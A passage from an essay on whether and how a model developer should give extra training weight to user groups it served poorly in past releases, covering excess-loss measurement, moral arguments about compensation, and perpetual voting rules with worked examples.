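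If the reference loss for group $g$ is too high by $\delta_g$, the recorded excess loss is too low by the same amount. If the error is equal for every group, it does no harm, because the differences between groups don't change. Konti and colleagues prove that when a model is chosen using faulty references, its largest true excess loss is at most $\max_g \delta_g - \min_g \delta_g$ above the lowest possible. That bound applies to a single choice of model. In a running total, the error for each group grows to $T\delta_g$ after $T$ rounds, so after ten rounds the Swahili record is too low by 9.

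Guarding against a reference that is too high can make it too low. Konti and colleagues lower each reference by a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for small groups. This margin lowered the reference for a Swiss hospital with 123 patients from 0.237 to 0.027, which exaggerates the hospital's shortfall if the first figure was about right. They suspect that such unreliable references explain why their method did worse than competing methods on one version of the hospital data.

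Changing the reference model can also change who appears underserved. On their second dataset, Xie and colleagues first used a reference model trained on an equal mix, then one trained on a mix set by the first round's weights. The weight on forums fell from 16% to 4%, and the weight on conversations rose from 10% to 22%.

Excess loss misses one kind of neglect even when the reference is perfect. Chen and colleagues point out that noise often reflects information that nobody collected, so measuring more about a group can lower its best attainable loss. If C's loss can't fall below 1.9 because the developer hired careless annotators for C, excess loss leaves out the part of C's loss that the developer caused. C then needs better data, and putting extra weight on the bad data would not help. To test whether a group needs more data of the same kind, Chen and colleagues train on increasing amounts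 and fit a curve, $\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$, to the group's loss, where $n$ is the number of examples. If the curve is still falling, more examples will help. The level $\delta$ where the curve would flatten is hard to estimate from a limited sample.

When measuring successive releases, the developer must also decide whether to keep the same reference or update it. Every group might look well served today compared with a reference from 2023. Updating the reference with each release keeps the standard current, but the record then combines shortfalls measured against different standards.

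### Improvement, share of training and satisfaction

Improvement needs no reference, and noise cancels out when we subtract one model's loss from another's on the same group. But a total of improvements keeps almost nothing of the past:

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}\big(L_g(\theta_{t-1}) - L_g(\theta_t)\big) = L_g(\theta_1) - L_g(\theta_T).$$

The total depends only on the first and last models. A group that waited nine releases for a fix gets the same total as one that waited a single release, so the measure can't support a claim based on how long a group waited.

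Improvement also doesn't distinguish a group the model has already mastered from one it can't learn. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports nearly flat, noisy loss curves for sets of math problems, Enron emails and Ubuntu chat logs. On sources with the same names, Xie and colleagues' method cut the share of math problems by about 90% and more than doubled the share of Enron emails.

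One compromise is to measure how much of the gap between the starting loss and the reference loss remains. The survey of data mixing describes this method under the name Velocitune. With the previous release in the table as the start, 100% of the gap remains for A, 75% for B and 50% for C. A again looks worst, although its gap is only 0.2.

The share of training a group received measures effort instead of results. The developer knows it exactly, and noisy data don't distort it, so it is a good way to check a complaint that the developer ignored a group. It is a poor measure of how well the model serves the group. Training on Catalan text also improves the model's Spanish, but that text counts towards another group's share. A group with noisy data can receive half the training and gain nothing. A group's share of the data can also differ from its share of influence on the model. *Beyond Data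 Schedule* (2026) kept the mix of text fixed and multiplied only the loss on math, which improved scores on both a math test and a general knowledge test.

Satisfaction is closest to what people care about in a release, but ratings depend on what people use the system for. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017) found clear differences between age and gender groups in the raw figures for Bing, Microsoft's search engine. After adjusting for the context of the searches, it found no difference between men and women and slightly higher satisfaction among older users. People can also misreport their ratings to gain influence, and those who give up on a model stop rating it.

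### Totals and means

Comparing groups by their total loss is a common mistake, because the total grows with the number of examples. Suppose the developer samples 1,000 conversations, 500 from group A, 300 from B and 200 from C, with average losses of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The totals are 500, 450 and 400, so A appears to be the worst served although it is the best served. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, call this frequency bias and use each group's mean loss instead.

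A developer may still think that larger groups should count for more. Multiplying each group's weight by the number of people in it applies that judgment openly, which is better than weighting groups by traffic. A mean can hide a similar problem within a group, because averaging over conversations gives heavy users more weight than occasional ones.

The mean loss for a small group is based on few examples, so it varies a lot from round to round. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) found that noisy losses of this kind can make the weights in DoReMi swing widely. Konti and colleagues smooth each group's loss with a running average before they update its weight. They use past losses only to estimate the group's current loss more accurately, not to compensate the group for poor service in the past.

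### Unlabelled, overlapping and changing groups

To track how well a model has served a group, developers need to know which examples belong to that group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that every training example has a group label, but developers often lack these labels. Some methods infer the group from the loss. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) describes one that trains a first model and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong. This can help within a training run, but the set of examples that the model gets wrong has a high loss by definition and changes after every update, so it has no record of past service to measure. Some of these examples may also be bad data. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) warns that examples with a high loss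 may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable loss from each example's loss.

Overlapping groups cause double counting. If a Swahili speaker who likes short answers has a bad conversation, it goes into the records of both groups, and a rule that adds the two records counts it twice. The developer can make a separate group for each combination of traits, but ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, many with too few people to measure.

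The groups that show a gap may also be the wrong ones to give more weight in training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) discusses a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex didn't help. The model was using chest drains and monitoring wires as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and how often these appeared in the images differed between men and women. The gap disappeared when researchers balanced the test images for those objects. Alloula and colleagues then trained 306 models on four datasets, using different groupings, and some groupings gave worse results than ordinary training. A developer may therefore need one set of groups to record who was badly served and another to decide what to train on.

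Group definitions also change between rounds. Suppose "Portuguese speakers" had an average excess loss of 0.5 over ten releases, and the developer then splits them into Brazilian and European users. If two thirds of the users are Brazilian, the true averages could be 0.3 for Brazilians and 0.9 for Europeans, and giving both new groups a record of 0.5 would be wrong. To work out the right records, the developer needs to have kept the old test results for individual users, along with where each user lived.

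When groups are defined by difficulty, examples constantly move between them. Panaganti and colleagues group problems by how often the model has recently solved them. They move a problem only when the model's success rate on it crosses the boundary by a set margin, so that chance results don't move it back and forth. But a problem still leaves the hardest group once the model learns to solve it, so that group's record can stay bad even if the model improves on every problem that was ever in it.

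## Does a past shortfall create a moral claim?

A service record can show that a model served a group badly for ten releases, but not that anyone owes the group something for it. That takes a moral argument, which has five premises:

1. The group had a claim to good service.
2. Earlier releases left that claim unmet.
3. An unmet claim persists after the shortfall ends.
4. The developer can still compensate the people who held the claim.
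5. Extra weight in later training is a suitable form of compensation.

If all five are true, the developer has a reason to favor the group even when the model now serves it as well as any other group. Most of the relevant philosophy is about people's lives, stolen land or scarce medicine. Castro's *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* discusses machine learning, but in connection with predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Applying these arguments to training weights extends them in a way the philosophers did not.

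### Present need, equal totals and repair

People can favor a group with a bad history for three reasons that are easy to confuse. *Present need* gives priority to the group the model serves worst now. *Equal totals* gives priority to the group that has received the least in total, whatever the cause. *Repair* gives priority to a group that the developer wronged, even if that group is ahead of the others. The five premises are an argument for repair.

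All three reasons often favor the same group, but they can favor different ones. Suppose a model has had eleven releases, and three equally large groups have rated each release from 0 to 10.

| Group | Ten earlier releases | Current release | Total | Cause of the low ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax advisers | 8 each time | **4** | 84 | A new tax law, passed after training ended |
| Speakers of a rarely written language | 4 each time | 7 | **47** | Too little text existed anywhere |
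| Blind users | 8 in seven releases, 3 in three | 7 | 72 | **The developer dropped its screen-reader tests to save money** |

The tax advisers would get priority if it were based on present need, the speakers of the rarely written language if the aim were equal totals, and the blind users if the aim were repair, because only the blind users' low ratings were the developer's fault.

Each reason for priority also requires different information. Judging present need requires only current ratings, while equalizing totals requires a record of how well each group has been served. Repair requires knowing why each shortfall happened, which a running total of losses or rewards doesn't show. A rule that sets weights from such a total can even out what groups have received, but it treats bad luck and negligence alike.

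The reasons also stop applying under different conditions. The blind users lost five points in each of three releases, so the developer owes them about 15 points. It would owe them the same amount even if their total were the highest of the three groups.

### What the developer owed

John Broome's theory of fairness is useful for the first two premises because it starts from claims. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that, for Broome, a claim to a good is a reason to give it to someone because of a duty owed to that particular person. Benefiting from the good isn't enough. Someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbor they once helped, but very few other people owe them an onion. Catalan speakers would benefit from a model with better Catalan, but that alone doesn't mean the developer owes them one.

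A developer could object to premise 1 by saying that a company owes its users only what it sold them, and that dissatisfied users can leave. This objection succeeds against some groups. For example, a person who tries a free chatbot in a language the developer never offered to support has little to complain about. But Broome's examples of sources of claims include needs, rights and debts of gratitude, and some users can point to one of these. Subscribers who pay the same price for the same advertised service have equal claims to it, and people whose ratings helped train the model may have a claim in gratitude. Some users also can't easily leave, because their employer or clinic chose the model. Premise 1 is therefore true of some groups and false of others, and a developer can't tell which from test results.

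In Broome's theory, people should get what they have a claim to, and they should get it in proportion to the strength of their claims. Only the second requirement concerns fairness. If ten releases served every group equally badly, all the users could complain, but none would have been treated unfairly relative to the others, and the developer would have no reason to favor one group now. An argument for priority therefore requires a shortfall relative to other groups.

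The two requirements also apply to B and C in the running example, which have both waited three months for a fix, though C has two thirds as many people as B. Fairness in Broome's sense doesn't add claims together. If a doctor can save either one person or two others, and all three have equal claims, then either choice is unfair to somebody, and only saving nobody would be perfectly fair. Numbers matter under the other requirement, because satisfying more claims is better. So each member of C has as strong a complaint about the wait as each member of B, but the developer still has a reason to help B first.

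Premise 2 requires that a claim went unmet, and whether one did depends on what people had a claim to. Piller gives the example of scarce life-saving treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have a stronger claim to the treatment than the old. If sick people simply have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference. Broome's theory doesn't settle which claim people have. Users of a model might have a claim to good service over the years, in which case past bad service strengthens their claim today, much as being young strengthens a patient's claim to treatment. Or they might have a claim to good service from each release, in which case two groups that are equal today have equal claims on the next one, and any claim to redress for earlier releases is separate. Much of the moral disagreement about history-dependent weighting is about which of these claims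 users have.

Users might instead have a claim to a fair chance. Castro explains that when a good can't be divided, as with one kidney and two patients, a lottery can satisfy fairness to some extent. Suppose the developer in the running example draws lots for each month's fix, and C loses every draw for a year. C had a chance each month, so its complaint is weaker than if the developer had deliberately chosen A twelve times. A record of results would look the same in both cases, so the developer would also have to record how it made each decision.

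### Models that nobody used

Premise 2 is false for the intermediate models in a training run, because a claim to good service is about the service people receive. If the finished model is poor at Hindi, Hindi speakers may have a claim because that is the model they use. Their claim would be no weaker if the model had been excellent at Hindi halfway through training and then lost the skill.

A developer can wrong people through its process even if the result turns out well. A developer who never checked the model's Hindi, and released a good model by luck, was careless towards Hindi speakers. But the carelessness was in not checking, and a high loss on Hindi text partway through training is not evidence that the developer failed to check, because it may have scheduled that text for the end of the run.

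A few people do come into contact with intermediate models. Annotators rate their answers, and an annotator who has to read abusive answers in Hindi all day may well have a claim against the developer. But that is a worker's claim to better pay or protection, and giving Hindi more weight in the next thousand training steps would not meet it. If test users rely on an unfinished model for real work, the model counts as released for them.

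### Whether the claim lasts

The best-known challenge to premise 3 is that justice can change with circumstances. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own waterhole. Out of greed, group F unjustly forces its way into group G's waterhole while keeping its own to itself. Then a drought dries up F's waterhole and every other one in the east except G's. F now has a right to share the remaining water, so its use of G's waterhole is no longer unjust, and the changed circumstances have *superseded* the injustice. Waldron developed the argument to address land that European settlers wrongly acquired from Maori in New Zealand. The population there is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, and new farming methods and technology have transformed what the land can provide.

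Something similar could happen to a model's default behavior. Suppose a developer promises lawyers long answers with citations, then breaks that promise by shortening the default answer to attract new customers. A year later the lawyers have moved to a separate legal product, and nearly everyone still using the default reads it on a phone. The lawyers once had a claim to the long default, but they can't demand it back now because a short default has become the fair choice for the people who use it.

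Waldron's thesis applies to wrongs that seem to be continuing. Waldron treats whether G should get compensation for the time before the drought as a separate question, and accepts that apologies and at least symbolic compensation may still be appropriate in New Zealand. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, objects to Waldron's argument, reading it as also dismissing claims to reparation, which makes up for the wrong. Harrison argues that changed circumstances can defeat a claim to restitution, the return of what someone took, but not a claim to reparation.

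If the model serves two groups equally well today, the only remaining question is whether the group it once served badly is owed reparation. Waldron argues that new circumstances can supersede an injustice. Here the developer has already closed the gap, so there is no continuing injustice to supersede. His argument defeats a cruder version of premise 3, on which a group can always demand the share of training it should have had years ago, but not the claim to compensation for ten bad releases.

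The argument also doesn't support letting every claim fade at a fixed rate. According to Waldron, claims can be superseded by changes that tend to accompany the passage of time, such as changes in people's expectations or the quality of the evidence, but not by the passage of time itself. A past discount factor shrinks every old shortfall by the same proportion each round, whatever else has changed. This may match how people feel about old disappointments, and it may be good engineering, but a moral defense would have to show that the claims themselves weaken at about that rate, perhaps because the people who held them gradually leave.

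Critics of the supersession thesis worry that it rewards anyone who can keep an injustice going for long enough. Developers would face a similar temptation if closing a gap also cancelled the debt, since they could neglect a small group for years without ever having to compensate it. Waldron replies that an injustice should stop now, whatever might justify the arrangement later, and that we shouldn't treat people unjustly just to deter future wrongdoing. But neither point is a reason for developers to withhold compensation, because compensation that a developer pays for with its own money treats nobody unjustly and also deters neglect.

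### Equality over a lifetime or at each moment

Equal totals doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong, so it could justify priority in cases where repair doesn't. But philosophers disagree about whether equality applies to totals. Bidadanure (2014), in *Treating Young People As Equals*, explains the dispute with a diagram by the philosopher Larry Temkin. Anna is born twenty years before Bob. Each lives for about eighty years and has 20 points of well-being in total. In each of the three twenty-year periods when both are alive, Anna is one point better off. Their complete lives are therefore equal, but comparing them over the periods they share gives three points of inequality.

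The two methods give different answers when groups are equal today. Suppose group 1 rated each of the previous ten releases 8, group 2 rated them 5, and both rate the current model 8. Over the next ten releases, the developer can keep both groups' ratings at 8 or favor group 2, raising its ratings to 9 and lowering group 1's to 6.

| | Keep the groups equal | Favor group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups' totals | 30 | **0** |
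| Differences at each release, added up | **30** | 60 |

Comparing the groups' totals across releases supports favoring group 2, but comparing them release by release supports keeping them equal, because a new inequality in the other direction doesn't remove the old one. Dennis McKerlie, who argues that inequality within a period of a life matters in itself, imagines two castes that swap places every twenty years. Each caste dominates the other for the same length of time, so their lives are equal overall, but few egalitarians would approve of the society.

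In *Equality of when?*, Galanis and Veneziani consider a further method, which compares people at matching stages, such as one person's childhood with another's. This method is sensible when groups arrive at different times, because equalizing totals would overcompensate the latecomers. If a developer adds Swahili in the eleventh release, we would compare the model's first year of Swahili with its first year of French, and Swahili speakers would have no complaint if the two were equally poor. If two groups started together, they reach each stage in the same release, so comparing matching stages and comparing simultaneous periods both favor keeping the groups equal.

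Norman Daniels defends some inequalities on the ground that everyone is on each side of them at some point. Free buses for people over 65 treat the old and the young differently, but everyone who lives long enough gets to ride them. This defense doesn't cover free university for people born in one decade and not the next, since people can't change when they were born. Language groups are like birth cohorts, because a Swahili speaker won't become a native English speaker over time. Beginners are more like an age group, and a model that serves experts better could still treat all its users alike over time, as long as the beginners stay and become experts.

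Daniels then asks how prudent planners would spread a fair share of resources over a life. Bidadanure concludes from the answer that people should have enough at every age, and that institutions should invest early in life where this brings larger benefits later. Users might likewise accept a mediocre first release if the feedback from it led to a much better third one, but not a first release too poor to use. A temporary shortfall may therefore be a good investment for the group that experienced it and need no compensation. Prudence doesn't justify a gap between two groups, because one group's sacrifice then benefits another. Daniels leaves that kind of inequality to a separate theory of justice between people.

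McKerlie gives a counterexample to the idea that taking turns is enough for justice. In one city, old people live in miserable, overcrowded homes while the young live in comfort, and everyone experiences both. Bidadanure agrees that this is unjust, but attributes the injustice to how people relate to one another rather than to the gap in well-being. In a later reply to critics, *Justice Across Ages*, Bidadanure (2023) discusses two flatmates who can fairly take turns doing the chores, but not dominating each other. Unfair differences in benefits usually justify later compensation, but reversing a relation of inferiority later doesn't cancel it out.

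Most of a model's shortfalls can be partly made up later. People lose time when a model writes clumsy Portuguese, and better Portuguese can save them some time later. But if ten releases mocked a group's dialect or treated its members' ordinary questions as suspicious, later improvements would make up for the lost help without undoing the insult. Adding up a group's losses in a single record hides this difference.

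Comparing complete lives supports history-dependent weighting less than it seems to, because egalitarians who take this approach care about how well people's whole lives go, and a service record covers only one product. Lawyers whom a model has served badly may still be far better off than farmers whom it has served well, and someone who wants equal lives would not make the model worse for farmers to equalize the two groups' service records. Equalizing totals within one product makes sense only if the developer has a duty to treat its own users evenhandedly. That duty would have to come from claims of the kind Broome describes, so the case for equal totals depends on premise 1 after all.

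### Who holds the claim

Suppose 1,000 people in group C used the model during the bad releases. By the time the developer decides to make amends, 600 of them have stopped using it and 600 other members of C have started. Giving C extra weight in training now helps 1,000 people, but only 400 of them used the bad releases. The 600 who left get nothing, although some of them probably left because the model served them badly.

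This matters less if the claim belongs to the group as a whole. Waldron raises the same problem about Maori tribes. A claim to recover land presupposes that the tribe that lost it still exists, but the tribes have changed greatly since the nineteenth century, and many descendants of their members now have little to do with them. Still, a tribe has institutions and a shared history. So does an association of blind people, which can hold a claim while its members come and go, and can tell the developer what compensation it would accept. By contrast, "people who prefer short answers" is only a category that a developer uses for measurement. For a group like that, premise 4 has to be about individuals, and the more its membership changes, the less of the compensation reaches the people who were served badly.

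Claims based on a model's past failures are in one respect easier to settle than claims based on historical injustice. *A troubled inheritance* (2024) points out that when wrongdoers and victims are both gone, it is hard to say who owes what to whom. A developer that shipped a bad release last year is usually still in business, and many of the people who used it are still customers. The arrival of new users doesn't weaken those people's claims.

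Newcomers have a weaker claim. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* discusses a difficulty for views on which only people who suffered an injury can claim redress. People born long after an injustice might never have existed without it, so it is hard to say that it made them worse off. This difficulty, known as the nonidentity problem, hardly arises between releases a few months apart, which rarely affect who is born. But a person who joined after the bad releases can't claim an injury from having used them. Bad releases can still hurt newcomers indirectly. For example, a poor model might discourage people from writing in their own language online, leaving less text to train the next model. The current model will then be worse in that language, but this present need already gives the developer a reason to help.

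### Paying with training weight

Premise 5 is the weakest of the five, because shifting weight from group 1 to group 2 makes group 1 bear the burden of the developer's mistake. A refund would put the cost on the developer. It could also go to exactly the people who used the bad releases, including those who have left. If the model insulted people, an apology may be worth more to them than a refund or extra weight in training.

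A defender of premise 5 can answer that group 1 gained from the neglect. If the developer spent training on group 1 that should have gone to group 2, group 1 got better releases than it had a claim to, and asking the group to give up some of that advantage isn't obviously wrong. But this answer depends on how the shortfall came about. The developer that stopped running screen-reader tests saved money, and no other users got a better model as a result.

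A better answer is that the developer can pay for extra training. Weights within a run must sum to one, but the total amount of training is not fixed. The developer can hire more annotators for group 2, collect better data or train for longer, so that the model serves group 2 better and group 1 no worse than it otherwise would have. This works for skills such as Portuguese, where the main constraint is money, but not for a shared default tone, because any change towards one group's taste moves the tone away from another's.

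If giving one group priority has to leave other users worse off, Broome's theory limits how much. Castro notes that people with stronger claims should get more, roughly in proportion, which still leaves something for people with weaker ones. The 92 to 8 split that *APPA*'s weight formula gave for two groups with equal current results would be defensible only if group 1 still got reasonable service with 8% of the weight, or if group 2's claim was many times stronger, which a record of past rewards doesn't show.

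Better performance later can make up for some losses but not others. A translator who spent extra hours correcting a model's bad Portuguese can recover that time if the next few releases are unusually good, but even a very good model in June can't help a student who needed it for an exam in May.

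## Repeated voting that counts past losses

If past shortfalls should count, a developer needs a rule for how much they count. Voting theorists have studied a similar problem, in which the same people make one decision after another and some of them keep losing. Lackner's *Perpetual Voting* (2020) set out the basic model. In each round, every voter approves one or more options, and a rule picks one winner. Voters who approved the winning option win the round. The options can change completely from round to round. The rule can use the full record of earlier rounds but no information about later ones.

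Lackner compares eight rules. One of them, Perpetual PAV, adapts proportional approval voting, a method for electing committees. It gives each voter a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1+s},$$

where $s$ is the number of rounds the voter has won so far. The winner is the option whose supporters have the highest total weight. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, which falls to 1/2 after one win and 1/3 after two.

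### The running example, solved

Suppose ten voters represent the model's users, with five in group A, three in B and two in C. Each month, each group approves only the fix for its own complaint. In a simple vote, A wins every month and gets all ten updates. Under Perpetual PAV, the scores are as follows.

| Month | A | B | C | Who gets the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **5.00** | 3.00 | 2.00 | A |
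| 2 | 2.50 | **3.00** | 2.00 | B |
| 3 | **2.50** | 1.50 | 2.00 | A |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.50 | **2.00** | C |
| 5 | **1.67** | 1.50 | 1.00 | A |
| 6 | 1.25 | **1.50** | 1.00 | B |
| 7 | **1.25** | 1.00 | 1.00 | A |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Three-way tie |

Whichever group wins the tie drops below 1.00, so each group wins once in months 8 to 10. In total, A gets five fixes, B gets three and C gets two, exactly in proportion to the groups' sizes.

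The rule also applies to the developer who fixed A's complaint in January, February and March. In April the scores are 1.25 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. Members of B and C have equal weight because neither group has won yet, so B's complaint is fixed in April because B has more members. C's is fixed in May. By July each group has had the same number of fixes as in the table, despite the three months of neglect.

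This calculation is the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to divide seats in parliament. The method divides each party's votes by one more than the number of seats it already has, then gives the next seat to the party with the highest result. Lackner and Maly (2021) show in *Perpetual Voting* that Perpetual PAV always matches D'Hondt when each voter supports only one option and never changes it. Perpetual PAV also works when preferences change, unlike a fixed division of seats.

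### Three tests of fairness

The dispute over whether to compare people's totals or their situation at each moment returns in voting theory. Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh (2023), in *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting*, distinguish judging a whole series of decisions, judging each stretch of it, and limiting how long anyone waits between benefits. Lackner tests rules against three requirements:

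- *Simple proportionality.* If $n$ voters each want the same single option every time, then over $n$ rounds each option wins as many times as it has supporters.
- *Bounded dry spells.* There is a limit, depending only on the number of voters, on how many rounds in a row anyone can lose.
- *Independence of uncontroversial decisions.* Adding a round in which everyone agrees on one option doesn't change the outcome of any other round.

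The table combines Lackner's results with those of Lackner and Maly, who added Perpetual Phragmén.

| Rule | How it treats past results | Proportional | Bounded dry spells | Unaffected by uncontroversial rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Ignores them | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual PAV | Weight is 1/(1 + wins) | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Equality | One voter with fewer wins outweighs all those with more | No | No | Yes |
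| Perpetual Unit-Cost | Weight is 1 + losses | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Reset | Weight is 1 + losses since the last win | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Quota | Weight is the voter's fair share of wins minus actual wins | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Consensus | Everyone gains 1 each round, and the winners together pay $n$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perpetual Phragmén | Supporters share the cost of each win | Yes | Yes | No |

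Lackner's eighth rule picks the option that gives the highest product of the voters' win totals, and it has the same three results as Perpetual PAV.

The most obvious way to favor people who have lost before is to add 1 to their weight for each loss, as Perpetual Unit-Cost does. In the running example, this gives A six of the first ten fixes, B four and C none. C gets its first fix in month 15 at the earliest. C's members gain weight every month, but A's and B's members also gain weight whenever they lose, and each loss adds more to a larger group's total. Lackner and Maly prove that no rule whose weights depend only on the number of losses can be proportional. A developer who wants shares proportional to group size therefore shouldn't base weights only on a count of past failures.

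Uncontroversial rounds matter because much of what a developer does helps everybody. Suppose a developer using Perpetual PAV first makes ten fixes that all users want, such as stopping crashes. All ten voters then have ten wins and a weight of 1/11. Over the next ten contested months, A gets nine fixes, B one and C none. Another win hardly changes anyone's weight by this point, so the larger group keeps winning for much longer. A developer could produce the same result deliberately by adding popular fixes to the agenda. Under Perpetual Consensus, a unanimous round subtracts from each voter's weight exactly the 1 it adds, so the weights stay the same.

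It is less clear whether long losing streaks are unfair. Suppose 20 voters outvote a single dissenter 19 times under Perpetual PAV, and then 19 of the 20 become indifferent and approve every option. The remaining voter now has a weight of 1/20 against the dissenter's 1, and loses the next 19 rounds. This lets the dissenter catch up in total wins, but someone who cares about fairness in each period will see two long stretches of neglect instead of one.

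The guarantees against dry spells are also weak in large groups. With ten voters, a dry spell can last up to 17 rounds under Perpetual Reset and 18 under Perpetual Phragmén, while Lackner's limit for Perpetual Consensus is about 33. The first two limits grow linearly with the number of voters, and the third grows roughly with the square of that number. If a million users voted separately on monthly releases, all three limits would be too long to be useful. These rules make more sense for a small panel of representatives.

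### Simple rules and small groups

Users are more likely to accept a rule they can understand, but Lackner and Maly show that a simple rule based only on the number of wins, or only on the number of losses, can meet at most one of the three requirements, and never the one on dry spells. They found a slightly more complicated kind of rule that meets two, but its weights are fractions whose numerators encode the round number, which would be hard to explain. Whether rules of that kind can meet all three is an open question.

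Proportional rules can also round differently. Suppose A still has half the users, but the other half consists of five groups of 10%, each wanting something different. Perpetual PAV then gives A all of the first four fixes, because A's score in the fourth month is 1.25, while each small group's is 1.00. Perpetual Consensus gives A two of the four. When preferences are fixed like this, Perpetual PAV never gives a group less than its share rounded down, but it can give a large group more than its share rounded up. Perpetual Consensus never gives a group more than its share rounded up, but it can give a group less than its share rounded down. In a later paper, *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting* (2023), Lackner and Maly identify two rules with strong guarantees of proportionality and prove that the guarantees are incompatible. I expect protection against overrepresentation to matter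 more for a developer with one dominant language and dozens of small ones.

Lackner also simulated 10,000 series of 20 rounds of voting. Each series had 20 voters on a map, in clusters of 6 and 14, and each round had five new options at random places on the map. Voters approved the nearest option and any other at most one and a half times as far away. Lackner measured how many voters won their fair share of rounds and how unequally influence was spread.

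Approval voting, Perpetual Equality and a random rule did worst on both measures. The random rule drew a new order of voters each round and let them narrow down the options in turn. Its poor results are evidence against drawing lots for each month's fix, at least over a period as short as 20 rounds. Perpetual Equality resembles the worst-first rule in training, since it gives nearly all the influence to whoever has won least. Perpetual Quota did well on both measures, and in most of the other settings Lackner tried. Perpetual PAV spread influence rather unequally, although it is proportional in simple cases.

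### Keeping everyone's losses rare

A proportional rule can still leave people losing most of the time, as with C, who wins only two months in ten. In *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025) ask when a rule can ensure that nobody loses often. If one person wants pizza every week and another wants curry, one of them must lose at least half the time under any rule. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer therefore assume a limit on how often people conflict.

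With two options per round, a pair of voters conflicts when no option suits both. Let $C$ be the largest number of conflicts between any pair over $T$ rounds. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that some rule keeps each person's losses to about $\sqrt{TC}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If no pair conflicts more than once in 10,000 rounds, this bound is on the order of 100 losses each. They also prove that, in a case with 200 voters, no rule can guarantee everyone fewer than 50 losses. With five options and a similar limit on conflicts within groups of up to five, the bound rises from 100 to about 1,600.

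Their proof doesn't provide a practical rule for reaching this bound, but they give another rule with a somewhat weaker bound. It multiplies a voter's weight by a fixed factor, slightly above 1, after each loss, and picks the option that adds least to the total weight. Approval voting can leave a voter losing every round even when no two voters conflict more than once. Always satisfying the voter with the most losses can leave a voter losing half the rounds. A moderate response to past losses can thus protect the worst-off voter better than giving absolute priority to whoever has lost most.

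These bounds don't contradict the result that loss-based rules can't be proportional. They are useful only when most decisions can please nearly everyone, while proportionality matters most when groups want different things every time, as in the running example.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Because these rules keep a record for each voter, a developer doesn't need to decide in advance which groups exist. A Swahili speaker who likes short answers has one record, and no one has to choose whether to group that person by language or by preferred length. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) defines guarantees for any set of voters who agree. If 30% of voters approve an option in common in 50 of 100 rounds, they are entitled to 15 decisions.

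The guarantees differ in how they count the decisions a group gets. *Proportional justified representation* (PJR) counts a decision if any member approves it, even if it's a different member each time. Suppose two voters both approve option a, but the first also approves b and the second also approves c. If a rule picks b twice and c twice, PJR counts four decisions for the pair, although each voter approves only two of them. *Extended justified representation* (EJR) is stricter, since at least one member must approve the full number of decisions the group is guaranteed.

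How much a rule can guarantee depends on what it knows about the future:

| What the rule knows | Rule | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Past and present rounds | Sequential Phragmén | PJR |
| Also the total number of rounds | Method of Equal Shares | EJR, but only for groups that agree in every round |
| All preferences in all rounds | Proportional approval voting | EJR |

The first row applies to a developer who doesn't know next year's complaints. Sequential Phragmén, another name for Perpetual Phragmén, treats each decision as a load of 1 and divides it among its supporters so that nobody's total load gets too high. In January, the fix would add a load of 0.2 for each of A's members, 0.33 for B's and 0.5 for C's, so A wins. In February, a second fix for A would bring its members' loads to 0.4 each, so B wins with 0.33. The rest of the running example goes as it does under Perpetual PAV.

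Proportionality reduces the total number of wins. Giving A all ten updates would satisfy five people ten times, for 50 wins. The 5–3–2 split produces 25 + 9 + 4 = 38 wins, which is 24% fewer, and this percentage doesn't shrink over a longer period. A weaker guarantee reduces the total less. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) studies a guarantee of at least one win for every sufficiently large group that agrees often enough. For ten voters who each approve something in every round, the paper's bound implies that this guarantee preserves at least 53% of the maximum total over 10 rounds and at least 95% over 100.

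Chandak and colleagues also tried their rules on a survey about ethical dilemmas. They trained a model of each country's preferences and let the models vote on new dilemmas. Where countries disagreed, voting spread satisfaction much more evenly than following a single model trained on equal numbers of responses from every country. This is relevant to developers who hope that a better mix of annotators will solve the problem, because the single model's training data was already balanced by country.

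All these guarantees assume that people keep voting. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* that when voters miss rounds, dry spells get longer and influence becomes less equal. They trained a model on each person's preferences to vote in that person's absence, which usually restored fairness to about the level of full turnout. This could help with users who stop giving feedback for a while. It's less suitable for people who have left, since a developer would be serving a simulation of someone who no longer benefits.

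New users cause the opposite problem, because under Perpetual PAV someone who joins after ten months has a weight of 1, while a member of A has 1/6. Lackner leaves open how to treat newcomers. Giving them full weight is the simplest approach, but it would also reward anyone who closed an account and opened another.

### Hiding a preference to keep a higher weight

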